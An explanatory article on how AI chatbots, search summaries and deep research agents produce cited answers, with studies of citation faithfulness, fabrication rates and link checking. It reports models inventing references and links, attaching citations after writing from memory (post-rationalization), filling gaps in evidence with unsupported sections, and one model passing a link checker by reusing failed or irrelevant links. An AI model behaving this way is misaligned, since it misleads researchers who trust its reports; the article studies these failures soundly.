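# Using AI as advanced search for research: cited answers and conclusions that cannot be checked

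## How language models answer research questions with sources

A cited answer is a text in which a language model gives links or references for its claims. Chatbots, search engines and specialised tools for academic literature all produce cited answers, and many researchers now ask one of them a question before, or instead of, searching themselves. Readers can open a cited source and check whether it supports the claim, which they can't do when a model gives no sources. But these checks often don't establish whether the whole answer is right, because that can depend on sources the system never found or on a judgement that no single source contains.

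A researcher in education policy might ask a chatbot, "Do later school start times improve teenagers' grades?" Most chatbots follow roughly the same sequence of steps to answer this question.

### From the question to the answer

The model either searches first or answers from memory. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers building on its Claude models, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when the request draws on established facts or science fundamentals. The question about school start times could fit either case. An explicit request to look something up triggers a search, so researchers who want sources benefit from asking for them.

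If the model searches, it rewrites the question into queries. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. For example, when a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model sends off several related queries at once, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For school start times, the queries might be "later school start time academic achievement" and "delayed start GPA study". This wording affects the answer because neither query includes terms for studies that found no effect, so such studies will turn up only if they happen to match. According to Anthropic, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and some comparative questions take ten or more.

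A search engine then ranks pages against each query. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. An inverted index records which words each document contains. Many engines add a second index that represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and further models then re-rank the candidates. The second index helps the engine match a query containing "later start" to a study that uses "delayed bell times", but it also tends to let in more irrelevant results. A high rank does not guarantee quality. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI-assisted search, quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that human testers noticed early versions of their research agent consistently chose content farms, which are sites built to rank well, over academic PDFs and other more authoritative sources. The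 engineers reduced the problem by adding guidance on source quality to the agent's instructions.

The model may read the text of these pages or only short snippets. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a search, which returns a title, an address and a short snippet for each result, from a fetch, which returns the text of one page. Some agents skip the fetch and work from snippets. Sometimes the fetch fails because the page is gone or the site blocks automated visitors.

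The model may not see all of a page, even when the system retrieves it in full. Many systems split pages into passages and pass on only those that best match the query. In versions of Anthropic's tool dated February 2026 and later, Claude can write code that filters search results before they enter its context window, the text a model can take in at one time. Filtering saves money and removes clutter, but it can also remove details that matter. If a study of school start times found higher grades only in first-period classes, and the filter drops the passage that says so, the model writes its answer without that information.

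The model then writes an answer using the question, the remaining passages and what it learned in training. Citations are added as annotations on the text. In the format Google documents for its Gemini models, each annotation links a stretch of the answer, marked by its first and last character, to a web address. Anthropic's format adds the page's title and an extract from the page. The researcher sees a sentence such as "Students at later-starting schools earned higher grades", followed by a link.

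### References from memory and references from retrieval

Retrieval means finding documents and giving them to the model before or while it writes. Without it, a model produces a reference the same way it produces any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely next word or piece of a word. According to Metzler and colleagues, models learn relations among words during training but keep no usable link from a statement back to the documents that contained it, so they cannot identify the evidence for what they write.

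References also follow a regular format, which makes them easy to imitate. For a famous paper, the most likely string of author, title, journal and year may well be correct, because it appeared many times in the training data. For an obscure paper on school timetables, the model may combine a surname common in the field with a plausible title and a real journal, producing a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The process includes no lookup that would catch the error.

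With retrieval, a search engine finds an actual page, and the software can copy that page's address into the citation. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on FEVER, a large collection of factual claims for verification. Adding retrieval raised the correctness of the model's citations from 27% to 77%.

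Even with retrieval, the model can draw on memory. Yu and colleagues describe agents that fill gaps in the evidence with what they learned in training, commonly when the search found nothing for a required part of the report. If the researcher asks for a section on rural schools and no retrieved page covers them, the agent may write one anyway. Links can also fail. In *Using LLMs for web search*, the blogger Sethi reports that Claude linked to pages that were no longer online, and Sethi could not work out how Claude had cited them.

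### Two ways of attaching a citation

A system can attach citations while it writes or afterwards. To cite while writing, the model receives numbered passages and puts a marker after each sentence. To cite afterwards, the system writes a draft without references, then matches its sentences to sources in a second pass. The timing of retrieval is a separate choice, since a system can retrieve sources first and still attach the citations last. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that 58% of methods that rely on external evidence retrieve before writing, and 18% write first and retrieve later.

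Anthropic's Research feature is one product that adds citations after the answer is written. A lead agent plans the work and sends other agents to search in parallel, and a separate citation agent adds the references, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

Each method has a typical failure. Citing while writing needs little computation because it takes a single pass, but *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that it depends on how precisely the model follows the required format. It also tends to leave out citations. On FEVER, Saxena and colleagues' most elaborate method for citing while writing reached 94% correctness but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. The comparable method for citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and covered 74% of the sources. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, citing afterwards did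 better on both measures.

The exact figures warrant some caution. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and defines coverage in almost the same words as recall. If coverage and recall were the same, a method with 27% coverage could not score above 43% on correctness. The general pattern, that citing while writing produced fewer but more accurate citations on FEVER, is more useful than the size of the gap.

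Adding citations after the answer is written makes a different error likely, in which the cited page doesn't support the claim. Suppose the model learned in training that later school start times raise grades, and writes a sentence saying so. The matching step then searches for a page that resembles the sentence, and may find one that mentions start times and grades but reports results only for attendance. The citation looks normal, although the claim came from the model's training and not from the page.

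Something similar can happen even when the model cites as it writes. Wallat and colleagues, in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model reaches an answer without regard to the documents and then finds one to cite for it. A citation is faithful only if the model drew the claim from the cited source. To test for post-rationalization, the researchers took a statement from a model's answer, added it to an unrelated document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%.

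Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models and a better control. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available to it. Citations moved in this way for between 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set built from other web pages. When they removed the planted words, the effect disappeared. Three search agents that other groups had trained by rewarding correct answers did no better than the model they started from.

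Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful, but their test doesn't support that conclusion. The test measures how easily a few planted words can prompt a citation, and ordinary web pages don't contain phrases copied from an answer the model has yet to write. The experiments show that a model can choose a citation by matching words, so a link is weak evidence of how the model reached its claim. The researcher with the question about school start times can still open the link and check whether the page supports the sentence, even if the model didn't use the page.

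### History: from *Rethinking Search* to deep research

In a May 2021 paper, Metzler and colleagues at Google Research set out the idea of the cited answer. Search engines leave readers to find the answer in a ranked list, while language models write answers but cannot justify them. The paper proposed a system that would write an answer and cite evidence for each claim, as a good Wikipedia article does. It also proposed replacing the search index with a single model trained to hold the whole collection of documents, but the products that followed kept the index when they adopted cited answers.

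In December 2021 OpenAI's *WebGPT* showed how to build such a system around an existing search engine. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote. The system stored each passage the model quoted, along with the page's title and domain, and the model later wrote its answer from the question and the stored quotes. Training used around 6,000 demonstrations by people and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The references were mainly meant to help people grade the answers, since it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues warned that this kind of grading rewards a model for picking references that graders find convincing, even when they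 do not fairly represent the evidence. A few months later DeepMind went further with GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), by forcing the model to quote retrieved documents word for word. Raters judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotes supported it.

Commercial versions soon followed. Willison dates the first glimpses of usable products to early 2023, with Perplexity, launched in December 2022, and Microsoft's new Bing. Google added Deep Research to Gemini in December 2024, OpenAI released a product of the same name in February 2025, and Anthropic released Research that spring. These three are deep research agents, language models that search and read many pages over several steps and then write a report with citations. Willison had found the earlier attempts disappointing, but in 2025 he wrote that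 search-based research with AI now actually worked.

### The tools in use in late 2026

Researchers now have four main kinds of tool to choose from, and the choice decides what the answer can draw on.

| Kind of tool | Examples | What it searches | What it commonly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with web search | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | A general web index, usually with a few queries | Paywalled text, most books, pages that block automated visitors |
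| AI summary in a search engine | Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | The search engine's own index | Pages outside the index, sites whose owners keep them out of AI features |
| Deep research agent | Deep Research in ChatGPT and Gemini, Research in Claude | The web over many rounds, and sources the user connects | The same closed pages as a chatbot, unless the user supplies them |
| Scholarly tool | Elicit, Consensus, Undermind, OpenScholar | Databases of academic papers | The full text of many paywalled papers, most books, many reports from outside academia |

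Chatbot users often cannot see how the search works, and providers change it with little notice. In August 2026 Willison relayed figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbot answers for marketers. The share of ChatGPT's queries that restricted the search to a named website had stayed below 0.5% for weeks, then jumped to 16–17% on August 8. OpenAI had announced only that answers would be more reliable and more focused. ChatGPT could therefore have drawn on quite different websites when answering the same question about school start times a week apart.

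AI summaries appear in search results without users asking for them. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Users cannot turn the feature off, but after searching they can use a "Web" filter to see plain links. The summaries can show only pages that are already in Google's search index and can be displayed with a snippet.

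Deep research agents cover more sources but take longer and cost more. Sethi reports that Claude usually takes five to ten minutes and looks at about a hundred pages, though one question took almost seventeen minutes and 550 sources. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its system of several agents used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) as an ordinary chat, and beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test. These agents can also search beyond the open web. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* lists Google Workspace among the sources that Anthropic's system can search, and since February 2026 OpenAI has let users limit its agent to chosen sites and connect it to other data.

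Scholarly tools search a narrower but cleaner collection than the web. Elicit and Consensus each search well over 100 million papers. Elicit can pull details such as sample size into a table, and Consensus can sort papers by whether their findings support a yes or no answer to a question. Undermind searches in several rounds, evaluates papers one at a time and follows their citations. OpenScholar, an open system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, draws its answers from about 45 million open-access papers.

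None of this gives a tool access to paywalled papers, so it generally has only their abstracts. The abstract of a paper on school start times is likely to give the average effect but leave out the tables that break it down by subject or family income. A monograph on the history of the school day may be missing altogether. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by uploading files, but only with documents they already know about and can obtain. The share of relevant studies that a tool finds has to be measured and can't be inferred from the size of its database.

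### Search use and conclusion use

A researcher can use a cited answer as a list of places to look (search use) or accept its conclusions (conclusion use).

Sethi, unusually, uses AI almost entirely for search. Sethi skims the report for its structure, opens every link in a new tab and closes the report, because it often misrepresents its sources. The links are still useful because they include old personal sites and lecture notes that an ordinary search engine rarely surfaces. Ben Stolovitz, whom Willison quotes, has a similar habit. Stolovitz finds that language models reliably turn up primary sources that first searches miss, but worries that they also readily support any premise with citations.

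A researcher asking whether later school start times improve grades can use the model's answer to find studies, then read how each one measured grades and form a view. If the model has misread a study, the researcher loses only a few minutes, but if it has missed one, the researcher may never know. The researcher could instead take the model's conclusion that "the evidence indicates that later start times improve grades" and put it into a briefing for a school board. The briefing then depends on which studies the model chose and how much weight it gave to each.

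A researcher might check part of an answer by opening the source behind one important sentence, confirming that it supports the sentence, and relying on that sentence alone. Opening every link would extend this check to every sentence that has one, but not to the overall conclusion, which the model drew itself and which has no source to open. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of AI across the whole research process, finds that AI is most dependable on structured tasks whose results can be checked externally, and much weaker on work that calls for scientific judgement. For a school board voting on school start times, finding the studies is mostly a structured task of this kind. Deciding what the studies show together calls for judgement, and the board may have to vote years before its own students' grades show whether the model's conclusion was right.

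## What a citation must do for a claim to be checkable

Suppose a chatbot writes "Students at later-starting schools earned higher grades" and puts a link after the sentence. Six conditions must hold before that link gives a reader good reason to believe the sentence. The table lists them in order, each with an example that meets all the earlier conditions but fails that one.

| Condition | An example that fails it |
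|---|---|
| Existence: the source exists | The citation names a plausible article in a real journal, but nobody ever wrote it |
| Access: the reader can open it | The article exists, but it sits behind a paywall and the reader's library has no subscription |
| Topic: it is about the subject of the claim | The link opens a study of how night shifts affect nurses |
| Support: it supports the claim | The link opens a study of school start times that measured attendance and never looked at grades |
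| Faithfulness: the model drew the claim from it | The study did find higher grades, but the model wrote the sentence from memory and attached the study afterwards |
| Reliability: the source is itself trustworthy | The model took the claim from a mattress company's blog, which gives no data |

A broken link can mean that the source doesn't exist or that the reader can't access it, and the reader often can't tell which. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, attempts to open pages failed more often on sites that the agents' searches had not turned up, because some of the addresses were invented and some real sites blocked the agents. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a link a score of zero if the page is gone, times out or sits behind a paywall. That makes sense for a reader who wants to check the claim now, but it treats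 a real article behind a paywall the same as an invented one. Searching for the title in a library catalogue usually shows whether the article exists.

Onweller and colleagues also score topic and support, with a language model as the judge, and all 14 models they tested did worst on support. A reader can check access, topic and support by opening the page, but faithfulness concerns what happened inside the model, and reliability often depends on facts that aren't on the page.

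Support is the hardest requirement to define. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed putting "According to this source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree. A source can pass this test without containing the claim's words. In one of their examples, a page gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The page supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although it never gives his age. The claim must also make sense by itself. Nobody can test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what date is meant, or "It raised grades by 5%", taken from the middle of an answer, without knowing what "it" is.

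Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source out of their test. A claim from a mattress company's blog passes as easily as one from a large trial, so a reader who has confirmed that a source supports a claim still has to decide whether to believe the source.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures give a score for a whole answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them as follows:

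Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the outside world

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

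Suppose an answer about school start times makes five claims and has six citations.

| Claim | Its citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many high schools start before 8 a.m. | One page that gives this figure | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Teenagers fall asleep later than young children | One study that found this, one about nurses | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3. Later starts have no effect on attendance | One study that found attendance improved | No | 0 of 1 |
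| 4. Most parents favour a later start | None | No | None to count |
| 5. Later starts raised maths and reading scores | One study of maths, one of reading | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two into a single score, the harmonic mean, which is 63% here.

Small changes in the scoring rules change these numbers a lot. Liu and colleagues count sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a single claim. If the answer joined claims 1 and 3 into one sentence, the whole sentence would fail, and the good citation for claim 1 would no longer count. Recall and precision would both drop to 50%, even though the facts and links were the same.

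Onweller and colleagues' method would give a much lower score. Their software judges each pairing of a sentence and a citation separately, and it applies a citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage. If the five claims formed one paragraph, claim 5's two citations would also apply to claim 4, making eight pairings. Neither study behind claim 5 covers both maths and reading, so a strict judge would fail both of claim 5's pairings. Only two of the eight would pass. Readers need to know which rule produced a "citation accuracy" figure to interpret it.

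A helpful citation can also lower precision. If claim 2's second source had confirmed half the claim, it still wouldn't count, because the other source supports the whole claim by itself. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) objects to a similar rule in ALCE, a widely used benchmark, because it may penalise answers too heavily for extra citations.

Neither measure accounts for which claims matter. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al.) includes an example question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer was three months, but all five citations were attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", so the three months had no citation.

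Liu and colleagues paid 34 people to apply the measures to four search products of early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Each product received 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. The share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. These figures are too old to show how well current tools perform.

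The same audit found that judges rated answers from products with lower precision as more useful. The reported correlation of −0.96 appears to rest on four data points, since the averages for the four products give about the same figure. Liu and colleagues' explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat, which had the highest precision, often copied sentences from the pages it cited. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution, which the citations supported but which didn't answer the question.

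Human judges are expensive, so most later work automates the scoring. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), which introduced ALCE, uses a model that tests whether one text follows from another. The model's judgements matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Because it can't detect partial support, it wrongly rejects some citations that help. Human judges also disagree with each other. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on a little over 82% of the hardest judgements.

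### Whether the model used the source

Recall and precision don't measure how the model arrived at a claim. When the 2023 audit came out, Liu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that it wasn't clear how often the models relied on what they had retrieved. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

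Faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical to a reader, so researchers change the documents and see whether the answer changes. If a citation is faithful, altering the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model change its answer or get the answer elsewhere, and adding irrelevant material should leave the citation unchanged.

The planting experiment by Wallat and colleagues, described earlier, tested the prediction about irrelevant material. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. The planted statements were often just a name, such as "Emperor penguin". The 12% rate was for random documents. The rate was 57% for documents that the search had returned but the model had not cited, and 55% for documents that the model had already cited for something else.

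The paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is the rate at which planted words attracted a citation in one condition, among answers that repeated the original statement. Khan and Bhuyan repeated that condition with a 7-billion-parameter model, on questions from the same collection, and got 14%.

Khan and Bhuyan also showed how badly a missing control can mislead. When they planted words in passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer, it went on to cite 79% to 90% of them. Without the planted words it cited all of them, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited. Without that comparison, 79% to 90% would look like a very high failure rate. They also acknowledge a more charitable reading of the whole method, which is that the planted words really are in the document, so a model told to answer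 from its documents could reasonably cite it.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the prediction about altered facts. They took answers containing a date or other number that also appeared in the retrieved passages, replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the questions again. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model cited them and wrote that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, which was faithful to the passages but false. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages.

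Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. In the four models that cited regularly, 89% to 100% of claims from memory still had a citation. The rate rose with size within one family of models, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to the models that researchers use.

The rates also depend on how far the false number is from the true one. For one model, moving dates by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving them by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. It is sensible for a model not to date a 1970s film to the 1850s, so the test partly measures good judgement. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model repeated the false date but added a warning that it looked wrong.

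Abbas and colleagues also ran automatic support checkers on the answers, and the checkers did no better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They conclude that checking support can't detect this failure, which is true when the cited page agrees with the claim, since the page then supports it whether or not the model used it. But in their experiment, the cited passages no longer contained the number the model gave from memory, so a person who opened one would have had a good chance of spotting the mismatch. The test shows that the checkers missed numbers that the cited passages didn't support.

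Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B to find which parts of its internal state make it add a citation. They gave it the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of the internal state from one run to the other. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", much depended on whether the name "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. The model's representation of its own answer, "Kampala", mattered less than they had expected. They suggest that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites. They didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so this remains a hypothesis about one small model.

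There is less evidence about commercial products. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok with the pages their searches had returned. Depending on the product and setting, 14% to 53% of claims matched pages that the system had found but not cited. A match doesn't prove that the model used the page. If it did, these answers have the opposite problem, because the model used a source without linking to it.

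### Whether faithfulness matters to a reader

Suppose the cited study did find higher grades, but the model wrote the sentence from memory and attached the study afterwards. If the reader opens the study, finds the result and judges the methods sound, the reader seems to have lost nothing. A historian who remembers a date and then looks up a reference for the footnote does much the same. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that confirm an output from sources that caused it. A lawyer checking whether a generated document follows local law needs the text of the law, whether or not the model was trained on it.

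The best argument on the other side is that the model may have written the sentence first and then looked for a study to support it. A study that found no effect could have changed the sentence if the model had worked from the evidence, but no study can change it if the model searches afterward, and the model may find a supporting page even when most research contradicts it. A good trial with 10,000 students is evidence about grades however the model found it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that such a page lacks "confirmatory power". But the reader can't take one supporting study as a sign that the research as a whole supports the claim.

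Faithfulness also matters more when the reader can't judge the source. Wallat and colleagues point to law and medicine, where documents are complex and readers may rely on an answer because they believe the model worked from them. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by language models, distinguishes whether a cited case is real and accurately described from whether the model's verdict depends on it. If a court later overturns the case, a lawyer would expect the verdict to change, but it might not if the citation is unfaithful.

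A researcher checking a single factual sentence needs only support and reliability. Faithfulness also matters when the researcher relies on citations without opening them, or treats the citation list as the evidence that produced the answer.

### Hard cases

Some claims combine two sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that credits cycling with better heart health and lower cholesterol, with one source for each benefit, and both citations count as support. Rashkin and colleagues discuss a claim that adds the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558. A reader can confirm the sum but has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. If one page reports that a school district moved to a later start in 2019, and another reports that its grades rose in 2020, together they support "The district moved to a later start, and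 its grades rose the next year". They don't support "The later start raised the district's grades", because neither page states this or gives evidence about the cause.

A paraphrase can often drop a detail safely, but dropping a limit changes the claim. Suppose a study of 9,000 students found that later start times raised grades in first-period classes. The study still supports an answer that leaves out the number of students. But if the answer leaves out "in first-period classes", its claim is broader, and under the rules of Liu and colleagues the study supports it only in part. This error is easy to miss because every word of the shortened claim appears in the source. The reader has to look for words in the source that limit who, where, when or how much, and check that the answer kept them.

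Sources also repeat one another. If a newspaper reports a study and a blog summarises the newspaper, both pages support the claim, but the reader still has evidence from only one study. Such repetition can even raise citation precision without adding evidence. In the worked example, adding two news stories that repeat claim 1's source would raise precision from 4/6 (67%) to 6/8 (75%). To find out how much evidence there is, a reader has to trace each page back to the original data and count the studies.

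A claim that something has not been studied is even harder to support with a citation. The best source for "Nobody has studied later start times in rural schools" would be a review that describes where its search for such studies was done and reports that it found none. A page that just doesn't mention rural schools isn't enough. Even the review supports only a claim about what its search had found by a certain date, and one new paper can make the broader claim false. If the model has only its own searches as evidence, the accurate sentence is "I found no studies of rural schools". Liu and colleagues don't require a citation for statements that a system makes about itself, so this sentence wouldn't lower recall. A list of the queries and databases is useful evidence for it, because the reader can repeat the search with better terms.

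## How often the citations fail

Invented sources are the easiest failure to count, because a cited paper or page either existed at some point or never did. Deciding whether a real source supports a claim takes judgement, and published rates of unsupported citations vary much more than rates of invented ones. The audits cover models released up to about mid-2026, so they exclude the newest systems available to researchers.

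### References written from memory

Early versions of ChatGPT invented about half of their references. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, gathered six studies covering 732 references, 51% of which were to works that did not exist. The rates in individual studies ranged from 17% to 94%.

Later models did better but still invented references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references (20%) in literature reviews it wrote on three mental disorders. The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This fits with models producing references from memory, since papers on heavily studied topics appear more often in the training data.

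GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent code that identifies an article online, for 33 of these invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who only checked that the link opened would have accepted those 21 references, but could have caught them by comparing the title on the page with the title in the reference.

The rate has continued to fall. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the details and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. The model could not search. Software looked for every reference in four databases. At low reasoning effort, 78% of the references matched a real record, 9% nearly matched one and 12% matched nothing. At high effort, 85% matched, 8% nearly matched and 7% matched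 nothing.

An unmatched reference may be a real work that the databases lack, and a near match may be a real paper with a garbled title. The invented share at high effort was therefore at most about 15%, and probably a good deal lower. GPT-5.5 produced these references without opening any sources or being told that the references had to exist. The matched share also varied widely between fields, from 53% to 86% at low effort.

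These figures matter to anyone using a chatbot with web search, because the chatbot may answer without searching. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* reports a test in which four models received the same 1,000 prompts from real users. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. If two researchers ask different chatbots the same question, one may therefore get references from the model's memory and the other from the web.

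### Invented links in answers that used search

Models with web search also invent sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links in ten systems' answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. They also checked 168,021 links in three newer models' answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields.

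Their software requests each page. If the site returns an error or doesn't respond, the software looks up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. An archived copy shows that the page once existed, so the software counts the link as dead. If there is no archived copy, the software counts the link as invented. For example, a link to a school district's report on its new timetable might fail because the district has since redesigned its website. The archive would probably have a copy of the old page, but it would have no copy for an address that the model made up.

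| System | Links | Invented | Dead, but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
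| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The links in this table add up to 23,269, but the paper's abstract gives 53,090 for the same ten systems. The larger number may include links from the 13 other systems whose answers Rao and colleagues had but left out of the analysis.

The four OpenAI models with no "once real" links produced about 110 failing links between them, and the archive had no copy of any. A search engine's index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a model that copied its links from search results should have cited a few. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models generated the addresses themselves, but could not see inside the products to confirm it.

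They also conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models with ordinary search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. That difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the deep research links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent cited 113 links per question, so its average report contained about 15 invented links, compared with one or two in an average report from OpenAI's agent.

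The archive test can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented. This is most likely for obscure pages, such as the minutes of a school board. Some websites also redirect any unknown address to their home page, so an invented address there may count as working, or as once real if the archive saved the redirect. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but counting real pages as invented pushes the rates up, and they don't measure which kind of error is more common. The range of 3% to 13% could therefore be somewhat too high or too low.

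Their comparison of fields is harder to interpret because it counts all failing links, including those to pages that once existed. A field can score badly because its websites are short-lived, even if the model invents nothing. Across Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the share of failing links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. The range was wider for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.3% of links failed in medicine, so the subject alone doesn't explain Claude's result.

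These results depend heavily on the assumption that Reddit links work. Reddit supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links, and it blocks most automated checks. Rao and colleagues opened a sample by hand, found that those links worked, and counted all Reddit links as working. If they had counted them all as failures, GPT-5.1's overall failure rate would have been 26.7% instead of 8.5%.

### Automatic link checking

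Software can catch most of these failures before the reader sees them. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, an 83-line program that applies the archive test to a link. They let three models call it while answering 435 of the expert questions, so the models could replace failing links. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

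These figures understate the remaining problem. The paper still classes 1.8% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers as likely invented, which doesn't fit a failure rate of 0.6%. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to each model's share of dead links.

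The model also has to act on the checker's results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the checker and then proposed the same failed links again. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, its answers still contained 48 invented links. This kind of checker tests only whether a page exists and opens, so a model can pass by replacing a dead link with a live one that has nothing to do with the claim.

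### Working links that do not support the claim

A citation is much more likely to point to a real page that doesn't support the claim than to a source that doesn't exist. In a May 2026 study, Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. But among the 11 leading commercial models, the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to it.

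| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

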